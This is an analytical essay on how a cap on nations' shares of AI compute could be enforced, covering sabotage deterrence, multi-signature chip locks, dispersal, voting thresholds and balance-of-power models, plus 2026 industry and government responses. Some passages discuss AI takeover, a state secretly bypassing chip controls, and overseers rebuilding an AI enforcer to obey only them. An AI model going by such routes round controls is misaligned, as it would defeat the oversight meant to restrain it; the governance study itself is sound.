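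Threatening to abandon a limit if another party cheats works best when the limit restrains all the parties about equally. A share cap restrains only those near it. Suppose four states hold 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of the world's compute under a 30% cap. If the first state cheats, the second can grow past 30% too, which is a real threat. The other two could already buy more chips, so releasing them from the cap changes little. Today no country except the United States is anywhere near 30%, so an American breach would give the others no useful new freedom. They would have to threaten something else, such as cutting off chip-making equipment.

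The penalty also destroys the cap. Aarne and Petrie warn that such an agreement could collapse very quickly, because everyone would still own plenty of unrestricted chips and could immediately use them for whatever the agreement had banned. A milder rule would let the others exceed the cap only by as much as the violator had. If one of the two largest states reached a 36% share, the other could too, and both would have to return to the cap together. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a violator that wanted to rebuild trust could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections.

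### Sabotaging the violator

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals would start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. If those failed, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

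Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the standoff safer by explaining these steps in advance, building data centres far from cities, and perhaps agreeing on off-switches under joint control. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades, so it could protect a cap in its early years but not enforce it permanently.

Enforcing a cap by sabotage doesn't require a dominant power, because the attacker can be much weaker than the target, but it does require a lot of damage. If a state holds 40 of the world's 100 units of compute, its rivals must destroy more than 14 of its units, over a third of its chips, to bring its share down to 30%. The number is that high because every loss also shrinks the world total.

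*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that attacks would be so thorough. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. An attack with the same success rate would leave the violator with 37% of the world's compute.

The essay's broader objection is that sabotage only delays a project. Developers can restore the last good copy of a model, and a weapon that destroys one type of chip may not work on another. In tabletop exercises the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing. A delay may not deter a government that expects lasting dominance. Its rivals would then have to threaten wider punishment, which would raise the risk of war.

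It is also hard to know when to attack. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a trigger, but MIRI points out that this could develop from ordinary programming tools in steps too small to justify a strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that spies who count chips and data centres could miss a new algorithm. They could also mistake a stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence when its owner was only planning a national cloud service.

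A toy calculation shows how common such mistakes could be. Suppose a rival makes a bid for dominance in 2% of years. Spies detect 90% of these bids but also raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. Only about 27% of alarms would then be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong almost three times out of four. But waiting for better evidence could be fatal if the alarm was real. Each side knows that the other faces this choice, which gives both a reason to strike first.

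A share cap would make the trigger for sabotage clearer. MIRI recommends acting at an earlier stage that outsiders can monitor, such as the production of chips or their concentration in data centres, and a limit of 30% of the world's compute is a trigger of that kind. The cap would not help with secret algorithms or make the sabotage more effective.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics partly by repeating that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. The ability to sabotage may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very resistant to hacking and other covert attacks, only the threat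 of missiles will remain.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the AI industry to be resilient enough to deter attacks. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favours resilience, along with mutual restraint, over threats of preventive war. Resilience would make false alarms less dangerous, but it would also protect anyone who violates the cap, because defences that keep data centres safe from unjustified attacks would almost certainly keep them safe from justified ones too.

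### Chips that need several signatures

Chips could do part of the enforcement themselves. A FlexHEG, the tamper-resistant device described in the previous section, can refuse to run forbidden work, so nobody has to attack anyone. But somebody has to write its rules. Aarne and Petrie's basic design gives this power to a few "approvers", which are major states or groups of states whose cryptographic keys the manufacturer builds into every device:

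1. New rules take effect only if every approver signs them.
2. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months. A chip locks if its rules expire before the owner installs new ones.
3. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.

The expiry date forces owners to keep up with changes, and extensions prevent one approver from shutting down the world's AI by refusing to sign.

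Choosing how many signatures an extension should require is difficult. Suppose three states are approvers and any one of them can grant an extension alone. One could publicly sign strict new rules, secretly extend the old ones, and keep using the old ones in some of its data centres. Chips could report which rules they were running, but the state might claim that any chips that failed to report had been lost in transit.

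Requiring two signatures out of three would prevent this, but two approvers could then coerce the third by threatening not to extend the rules, because the third could not keep its chips running with its signature alone. The two approvers' own chips would lock too, so the threat would be most convincing if they depended less on AI than the third did, or had secretly found a way around the device.

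Approvers could instead vote on new rules. If a rule needs *k* votes out of *n*, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block it. For example, blocking a rule that needs 5 of 7 votes takes three opponents, because two would still leave five supporters. Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few.

Voting makes it easier to act against a violator, but also against an innocent state. A majority could, for example, slow down a type of chip that only one country used. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand a veto, though states might accept a supermajority rule if each was unsure whether it would ever be outvoted.

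If everyone had a veto, a cap would be impossible to enforce, because the violator would have one too. For example, if chips kept running until all seven approving states agreed to disable them, a state over the cap could protect itself by refusing to sign. If its chips instead needed a new licence every month from any three of the other six states, four of those six could stop the chips by withholding their signatures. They could do this however weak they were, but they could also do it to a state that had obeyed the cap.

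To limit such abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that every device should always permit a minimum set of uses, even after its rules expire. These might include any work on a small cluster with slow connections, and running models that the authorities have already approved as safe. They compare this minimum to a bill of rights. A country in a dispute could keep AI running in its hospitals, for example, while losing the ability to develop new systems. The minimum would be difficult to build into early devices, and major states would still object to losing frontier research indefinitely.

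The most dangerous failure would free only one side from the rules. A state might discover a flaw that let its own chips bypass them, then use its veto to keep everyone else bound. If it could also block extensions, the others' chips would lock while its own kept running, giving it the dominance the devices were supposed to prevent.

If one state violated an agreement enforced by devices, the other states would have to break or replace their own devices before they could respond. If the agreement only verified compliance, they could respond immediately. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification alone would probably be more stable, unless a violator could win a decisive strategic advantage within hours.

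### Dividing the plants among rivals

American officials faced the same problem with atomic weapons. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. Governments and companies could carry out the less dangerous activities, under licence where necessary.

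The authority could not defend a plant against the country around it, and Barnard and colleagues thought that an international guard would be little more than a token. They proposed instead that the authority spread its plants and stockpiles around the world to maintain a "strategic balance" among nations. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others would still have similar plants on theirs, and the seizure would be a clear warning of war. Keeping stockpiles small and, where possible, in forms unsuitable for bombs would reduce what a government could gain.

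According to *international control*, from the US Energy Department's information office (OSTI), the plan deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, added enforcement to the revised plan he presented to the United Nations that June. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) demands swift and certain punishment for violators and would bar the five great powers from using their vetoes to protect them. It also keeps the plants dispersed. Baruch estimated that another country would need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but perhaps only 12 months after seizing a plant.

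Baruch's plan also required the authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge and gave it the sole right to research atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to have the power that comes with such a lead. An AI authority built on the same principle would have the world's best AI systems, and its members would need some protection against it.

Removing the veto would have allowed other countries to punish a violator, but it would not have given them the strength to do so. Acheson told Ross that talk of enforcement was only "paper talk". The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto and on abolishing existing weapons first, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicates that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.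 Nobody ever tested whether dispersal would work.

Spreading compute across countries would work better if the sites were of similar size. Suppose a joint body owned 100 units of compute, with 20 in each of five countries. A government that seized its 20 would face 80 elsewhere. If one country hosted 60, seizing them would give it a majority. Other countries would also have much less warning than under the 1946 proposal, since a government could start using a working data centre for its own purposes within hours unless the body could lock it remotely.

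Rivals could also divide the chip supply chain among themselves so that they could cut off a violator. Aarne and Petrie note that no country can now make leading chips alone, and that states could deliberately keep it that way. A violator would keep the chips it already had, so its share would fall only as fast as the rest of the world added more. A state with 40% of the world's chips would fall to 13% in a year if the world total tripled while its own stock stayed the same. If the total grew 10% a year, its share would take about three years to fall to 30%. If the violator made an essential part, it could withhold that part in return, which would stop everyone else's growth and keep its own share from falling.

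### A joint body that members can switch off

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal addressed mainly to European governments, combines several of these ideas. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few secure sites, develop the strongest models there, and let member states run them for approved purposes. If a member broke the rules, the organisation could withdraw access to its best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to general computing. Each step would require a larger share of the vote than the one before.

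This organisation would be the world's strongest AI power, so the proposal gives members several ways to restrain it. The organisation could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off its compute remotely. As a last resort, a state with missiles could destroy the organisation's sites, which would be far from cities for that reason.

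The low threshold would make a violator hard to protect. With ten members, any three could switch off a violator's chips, so it would need seven others on its side. But any three could also stop a harmless project, or threaten to do so until the rest gave them what they wanted. That might be tolerable if they could only pause research, but it would be much worse if they could switch off chips that ran power grids.

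Most countries could not use the military option. It would also fail if the organisation, or a state that had captured it, used AI to build a reliable missile defence. Gathering the chips at a few sites would undo much of the protection that the 1946 plan sought through dispersal.

### An AI enforcer

States could assign an AI system to disable excess compute and forbid it to do anything else. It would have no national interest, and nobody could bribe it with money. No detailed proposal for such a system seems to exist.

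If an AI system enforces the cap but people can give it orders, those people are the real enforcers. Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* warns that developers might be tempted to use a powerful AI system to take over, and that overseers might be too. It recommends requiring both groups to agree before the system carries out a task. This requirement must hold in practice as well as on paper. If the overseers could rebuild the system within a month so that it obeyed only them, the requirement would protect everyone else for only a month.

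An AI system that could defeat any state would itself be a singleton if nobody could give it orders, however narrow its mandate. It would have to decide what counted as a breach, including hard cases such as whether to count an ally's chips, and people could not overrule a bad decision. Like a world AI project with an unbreakable charter, it might pass Lovett's test for freedom from domination but probably not Pettit's.

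A safer AI enforcer would have no weapons. It could compare each state's holdings with the cap and issue the monthly licences that chips would need to keep running, under rules that several states had signed. It might work faster than a committee and show less favouritism. But its role would be mostly administrative, because enforcement would come from the signatures and the locks on the chips, with all their weaknesses.

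### Can a balance enforce itself?

All these arrangements rely on enough states being willing to act. Political scientists and economists have modelled when they would be.

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), Barry Weingast considers a ruler who faces two groups of citizens and needs the support of at least one. The ruler falls if both groups resist an abuse, but survives if only one does, and that group suffers for nothing. A clever ruler therefore robs only one group, and may share the proceeds with the other.

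As a toy example, suppose each group loses 1 unit by resisting and 3 by being robbed. The group that the ruler spares would lose 1 unit by helping the victims and gain nothing immediately. Helping makes sense only if it reduces the group's own chance of being robbed later by more than about 33 percentage points.

Weingast's solution is a publicly known limit that both groups will defend, whichever of them is the victim. A constitution can provide one, and so could a power cap. With a cap of, say, 30%, everyone would know when to act, provided they agreed on the measurements. If a state at 31% could plausibly claim to have 29%, its friends would have an excuse to wait. The model also assumes that the two groups can defeat the ruler together and expect to face him again. Neither assumption holds once an actor has a decisive strategic advantage.

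Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook model a world of states with no ruler above them in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986). In their model, any coalition with more than half of the world's resources can take everything from the rest. A state survives if it is "essential", meaning it can turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. It can save itself by offering some of its attackers a better deal.

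If four states hold 30%, 30%, 30% and 10% of power, no winning coalition needs the smallest state. Any two large states can win without it, and adding it to one large state isn't enough to win. The large states could therefore divide it among themselves. A 30% cap would forbid this, because three states can't hold everything without at least one exceeding 30%. But only the three large states could enforce the cap, and they would gain from breaking it.

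Niou and Ordeshook also find that resources stop changing hands when one state has exactly half. The others can't defeat it even if they all unite, and none of them will help it gain more, because with slightly over half it could conquer them all. In the model, wars use up no resources and their results are certain. States can also hand over resources in any amount, though data centres and territory are harder to divide so exactly.

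James Jordan gets a similar result in *Pillage and Property* (2006). In the version where wealth is power, any group can rob a poorer group without losing anything. An equal division among three holders is unstable, because two can rob the third and end up with half each. A division into one half, one quarter and one quarter is stable. The two smaller holders can match the largest by uniting. If one of them helped the largest rob the other, the largest would have more than half as soon as it took any of the proceeds, and could then rob its helper. Each smaller holder can foresee this, so neither helps.

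In general, a division is stable in this model if every holder's share is the whole, one half, one quarter, one eighth, and so on. In a move from one such division to another, any holder that gains must at least double its share. The winners together therefore gain at least as much as they started with, and all of that gain comes from the losers. So the losers must have started with at least as much as the winners, which means they were strong enough to have stopped them.

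| Division | Stable in Jordan's model? | Lowest share cap that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| One half and two quarters | Yes | 50% |
| Three thirds | No | 33.3% |
| Four quarters | Yes | 25% |
| Five fifths | No | 20% |
| Eight eighths | Yes | 12.5% |

A lower cap is not always more stable. With three actors, a one-third cap would forbid the only stable division in which all of them own something. With five equal holders, four could take the fifth's share and settle at a quarter each, and a 20% cap would stop them only if somebody enforced it.

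A balance this exact would be easy to upset. If the holder of half the world's compute made its algorithms 10% more efficient than everyone else's, its 50 units would do the work of 55, and the other two actors' combined 50 could no longer match it. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a 10% advantage is a lead of less than three weeks. War also harms the attacker, which gives the weaker side some margin. If an attacker had to be 1.5 times as strong to think a war worthwhile, it would need a lead of nearly three months.

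## Why would the leader accept a limit on itself?

About three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so a 30% cap could hardly take effect without American consent. The United States would have to give up more than half of its share, and it would agree only if it expected refusing to be worse.

### Racing as a gamble

Aarne and Petrie model the choice as a game between two rival states or blocs. If both keep an AI agreement, the existing balance of power survives and each side gets a payoff of 1. If one side cheats, the other abandons the agreement on finding out, and they race for dominance. Three quantities then matter:

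- *W* is the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for the agreement.
- *c* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, such as a great war or loss of control over AI.
- *p* is the cheat's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe.

Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. A cheat therefore expects W(1 − c)p, and the agreement holds if:

W(1 − c)p < 1

With W = 1.5 and c = 10%, the agreement holds as long as *p* is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. A state would need almost three-to-one odds of winning before cheating made sense. Aarne and Petrie think good inspections could keep a state from getting such odds, because a rival that detects cheating quickly can start racing almost at once, which keeps *p* close to 50%.

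If the race is dangerous enough, cheating is never worthwhile. Since *p* can't exceed 1, a cheat can expect at most W(1 − c), which is less than 1 whenever *c* is above 1 − 1/W. Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/W, which is correct only when W = 2. The correct threshold for W = 1.5 is 33%, but the printed formula gives 67%. For W = 4 it is 75%, but the printed formula gives 25%, so the misprint makes ambitious states look much safer to deal with than they are.

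The same formula shows when a leader would sign in the first place. At *W* = 1.5, a leader with an 80% chance of winning signs if it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. But Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. They think *W* would be near 1 for a state that cared little about gaining more, and between 2 and 10 for one that valued territory and resources in proportion to how much it had.

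Suppose a leader values power in proportion to its share, and a cap would leave it with 40%. Winning everything is then worth 2.5 times as much as the agreement, and the leader signs only if *c* is above 50%. The table shows how high the risk of catastrophe must be before different leaders would sign.

| Value of the agreement to the leader | 50% chance of winning | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
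| Two-thirds of victory (W = 1.5) | Signs at any risk | 17% | 30% |
| 40% of victory (W = 2.5) | 20% | 50% | 58% |
| 30% of victory (W = 3.3) | 40% | 63% | 68% |
| 20% of victory (W = 5) | 60% | 75% | 79% |

Few governments are likely to think the risk is as high as 50%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie double this to 10%, because the survey covered futures in which governments cooperate and probably left out lesser disasters, such as a war between great powers. Even a 10% risk would persuade a government with an 80% chance of winning only if it was nearly satisfied with the agreement.

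The model also overstates the appeal of signing in some ways. It treats defeat as no better than catastrophe, though Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth half as much as the agreement, the 17% threshold would rise to 23%. It also assumes that an agreement removes all risk of catastrophe. If a 10% risk remained, the threshold would be 25%.

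A more serious problem is that *c* stays the same however far ahead the leader is. A state that was almost certain to win could slow down near the end and use part of its lead to work on safety. Aarne and Petrie accept that their model leaves this out. A leader could use this possibility to argue against any cap, since a larger lead would give it more time to be careful, but other countries would have to trust it to use the time that way.

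### What else could persuade it

States are more willing to sign when they doubt that they will win. With W = 1.5, any state that thinks its chance of winning is below two-thirds should sign, even if the race carries no risk of catastrophe. A limit is therefore easiest to negotiate before a clear leader emerges, and in compute one may have emerged already. The American lead in chips does not settle who will win, though, because an unexpected advance in algorithms could still change who is ahead.

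A leader may also value extra power less as its share grows. If it values power by the square root of its share, having 100% is only about 1.6 times as good as having 40%, and a leader with an 80% chance of winning would accept the limit once the risk passes 21%. Most people's wants probably level off like this, but those of people who compete to lead great powers or AI companies may not.

Others could pay the leader to sign. With W = 1.5, c = 10% and an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader and 0.27 to its rival. The rival gets 1 from an agreement, so it could give the leader the extra 0.08 it would need and still do much better than by racing.

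Compensating a leader for accepting a cap is much harder if it values power in proportion to its share. If it races, it can expect 72% of the world's power, and its rival can expect 18%. The remaining 10% is the expected loss from catastrophe. Both would therefore prefer any division that gave the leader between 72% and 82% to racing, but a 40% cap forbids all such divisions. The others would have to compensate the leader with something the cap didn't count, such as money, trade or territory, and a leader that cared mainly about power might not accept it.

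The last reason is fear of attack. Aarne and Petrie warn that a militarily strong state that is falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use its forces while it still can. In the first example, where racing is worth 1.08, the leader would prefer to sign if it thought the chance of losing everything in an attack was more than about 7%. The leader facing a 40% cap would need to put that chance at 44% or more.

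### Promises that nobody can enforce later

The political scientist James Fearon explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states sometimes fight even though a peaceful deal would leave both sides better off. One of his reasons is the commitment problem, in which a state can't credibly promise that it will still honour a deal after it grows stronger.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Today the laggard has a 50% chance of winning, so it can expect 40 from a war. Next year, after the leader's AI has improved, the laggard's chance will be 10% and it can expect nothing. The leader would promise the laggard 45 next year, because keeping 55 is better than the 40 it would get from fighting now. But next year nothing will stop the leader from taking all 100, and the laggard foresees this, so it attacks today.

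A cap could prevent the war by stopping the shift in power. If the leader could never grow strong enough to cut the laggard's chance of winning below 50%, the laggard could still fight for its 45, and the leader's promise would be believable. The leader therefore has a selfish reason to accept a limit, because without one nobody can trust its other promises.

The leader also faces a commitment problem. If the United States went from 75% of the world's compute to 30%, the others would hold 70% and could demand further concessions. They could promise not to, but the United States would have no way to hold them to it. Reducing its share in small steps would help, since each side could stop if the other cheated and neither would risk much at once.

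### Limiting the use of power

John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that the winners of great wars have often done well by restraining themselves. A victor's advantage rarely lasts. The victor can use it to dominate others for a while, or to build institutions that give weaker states a say and protect them from abuse. Weaker states then have less reason to resist, and the victor gets an order it likes that may survive its decline. Ikenberry's main example of success is the United States after 1945, which tied itself to its allies through NATO and the new economic institutions. He thinks democracies are better at this kind of restraint, partly because outsiders can see how they make decisions and try to influence those decisions.

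The bargain depends on the leader expecting its advantage to fade. A state that expected AI to keep widening its lead would have less to gain from fixing the rules now. The American institutions also restricted how the United States used its power, not how much it had. Even those restrictions were often loose. In 1971, for example, the United States ended the dollar's convertibility into gold without its allies' agreement. The naval treaty of 1922 is closer to a cap, because the United States scrapped ships under it.

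Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader keeps growing but promises not to threaten other states' security. This follows the same pattern as the post-1945 institutions. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning the race and thinks the guarantee would leave it with 90% of the value of victory. It would sign even if racing were perfectly safe, because a certain 90% is better than an 80% chance of the full value. A promise to preserve the balance of power, by contrast, would take away most of what the leader hoped to gain.

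Other states would have trouble verifying either version of the guarantee that Aarne and Petrie describe. If the leader promised not to undermine nuclear deterrents, a treaty could restrict known threats to them, such as advanced missile defence. Guarding against unforeseen threats would require monitoring the leading country's entire research system, which might become possible if AI running on monitored chips did most of the research. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor an ally's protection would gain little from the promise.

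A promise not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons would protect those countries too. Tamper-resistant devices might show that a drone's AI refuses to take part in attacks. The parties would have to agree on whether a strike on an enemy's bases counts as defence, and ensure that nobody could swap the drone's chip in wartime.

Aarne and Petrie call the drone idea one of their most speculative. Fearon's problem also applies to both versions, so laggards have reason to demand a balance of power early, while they can still bargain, and the leader has reason to delay.

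### Why companies are different

A government can impose a cap on companies without their consent, so a company that expects a cap may accept a limit to influence its terms. But a government that wants its companies to beat a foreign rival may pressure them not to accept a limit.

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but little reason to stay small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that new AI laws should leave companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Both think liability isn't enough by itself. One reason is that a company can't lose more than it has. If a $500 billion company takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $5 billion.

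Antitrust law can obstruct a voluntary limit. American law allows a company to be large but restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint promise to build less could look like a cartel. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that companies don't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That is true of work each company does alone, but a cap on shares would require companies to act together.

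Investors mostly want growth. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went public in November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced new delays. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not obviously punish the company for a short delay.

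### What leaders said and did in 2026

Anthropic's original safety policy committed the company to pause development unilaterally if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

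Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes pausing as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The July version still promises that Anthropic will hold back in one case, when it has a model that can greatly speed up research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

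Under Anthropic's policy, the company would use a lead to improve safety, a possibility that Aarne and Petrie's model leaves out. The policy would stop Anthropic from using a lead recklessly, but it would never require the company to fall behind. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is ahead, and its board can change the policy after consulting a trust that oversees the company's mission. Anthropic published four further versions of the policy between February and July.

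In September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned of the threat to humanity, Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and other industry leaders said that AI development should slow down. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can reveal a company's activities but don't limit them.

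President Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown. He said that the US was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he also called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces". In the model's terms, he described a very high *W* and a low *c*, the combination that makes a leader least willing to sign. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that Congress was too divided to act and that major safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident.

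Amodei had asked the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking China's help with a global slowdown. China's foreign ministry responded by calling for cooperation and criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". A share cap might suit Beijing better than his plan, since a 30% limit would let China at least double its share of compute. But the Chinese statements did not offer any limit on China either.

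The two governments did take a practical step after the leaders met later that month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an American document on AI safety, encourages companies to admit evaluators. A hotline might prevent a misunderstanding, but it leaves both countries free to build as much AI as they like.

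Anthropic's biggest sacrifice was to postpone the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, the same day that OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on AI capability, and said Anthropic would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company had also paused some releases until it could improve its defences against misuse, and had limited its staff's use of one new model. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

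It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, it rises about 7% in 14 days and about 56% in 90. The wait sacrifices less than this, because older models and human researchers keep working. The Straits Times attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

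These delays did happen, but Anthropic chose them and can end them. Amodei wants legislation that binds every frontier developer, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. CyberScoop reports that he is open to limiting the compute companies use for AI research, but prefers holding back new models until they have adequate safeguards, because that rewards companies for making safer technology.

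Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. Amodei had already argued that stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He supports slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" because he thinks it would sacrifice little strategic advantage. That argument could not persuade the United States to accept a 30% cap, which would take away most of its advantage in compute.

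## Would many capped powers be more dangerous than a single authority?

A leader could also refuse a cap for an unselfish reason. Several powers of similar strength might race, fight or let cheap weapons spread, and competition between them might leave little room for most of what people value. A single world authority could forbid all of this. If it would govern tolerably well, a permanent cap would leave people exposed to dangers that only such an authority could stop, in order to prevent a rule they had no need to fear.

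### Dangers that rivals cannot control

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball. He calls this an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there are none.

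Three features of today's world make a black ball so dangerous. States cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. A cap on power removes none of these, and it could make the lack of reliable cooperation between states permanent by forbidding anyone to become strong enough to impose a solution.

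Bostrom describes several kinds of black ball, three of which bear on caps:

- **Easy nukes.** Anyone can cause mass destruction, for example with a nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million would use it, about 8,000 people alive today would.
- **Safe first strike.** A weapon gives a great advantage to whoever attacks first, so even peaceful governments attack out of fear. Bostrom lists swarms of killer drones and AI among the possible sources.
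- **Worse global warming.** Many actors each profit from doing slight damage, and the total is ruinous.

A lower cap means more powers, and each one adds a chance of catastrophe. As a toy example, suppose each power independently has a 0.5% chance per year of starting one. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 22% with one power, 71% with five and 92% with ten. This ignores that real powers would partly deter one another, but also that a single authority would have no rival to attack.

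In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

### What competition does to values

Rivals could also ruin the future without a war. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines a world of digital minds that can copy themselves. Those that spend time on art, friendship or play lose ground to those that only work and reproduce, until hardly anything worthwhile is left. He thinks only a singleton could reliably prevent this, for example by taxing the minds that give up everything for growth.

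A toy calculation suggests this could be slow but thorough. Suppose a ruthless actor reinvests everything and doubles in size every year, while the others spend a tenth of their surplus on things they enjoy and so grow 90%. If the ruthless actor starts with 1% of the total, it has half after about 90 years. A 20% cap would stop its share from growing after about 63 years, so a cap reduces the reward for ruthlessness. But five ruthless actors could together hold everything without breaching the cap.

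The AI researcher Beren Millidge disputed the premise in a talk in December 2025. He pointed out that plankton compete about as fiercely as anything alive, yet no single perfect species has replaced the rest. When one species does very well, the others gain by evolving to counter it, much as weaker states band together against a strong one. He also argued that competition produces kindness and honesty, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Competing AI systems might develop similar values for the same reason.

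According to Millidge, this happens only when agents have roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, ways to punish cheats, and memories of how others behaved. Their foresight must also be limited, so that they follow general rules such as "don't steal" instead of calculating each time whether theft would benefit them. A share cap would directly help keep power roughly equal. But AI systems might have too much foresight to meet the last condition. They might also merge with one another instead of trading, and a cap would have to treat that as a merger between rivals.

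Even if Millidge is right, humans may not benefit much. Parties gain from cooperating when they have something to offer each other. AI systems could treat their peers fairly and ignore humans, who would have little to trade and no way to retaliate.

### Are equal powers more likely to fight?

Political scientists have tested whether equal or unequal states are more peaceful, and equality generally comes out worse. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler compared pairs of leading powers between 1860 and 1975:

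| Situation | Cases | Major wars |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 10 | 5 |

If the five wars had fallen at random among the 20 cases, the chance of all five landing in the last row would be about 1.6%. But the sample is tiny, and the cases are not really independent because one war can involve several pairs.

Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) used a much larger sample, about 200,000 yearly observations of pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. It found that war was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger, but that this mattered less than whether the two were neighbours, allies, economically advanced or democratic.

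Results for the whole system of great powers are less consistent. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey (1972) found that greater equality among the great powers went with less war in the nineteenth century but more in the twentieth. Dominance by one state has not been especially peaceful either. Nuno Monteiro calculated in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended, mostly with much weaker opponents.

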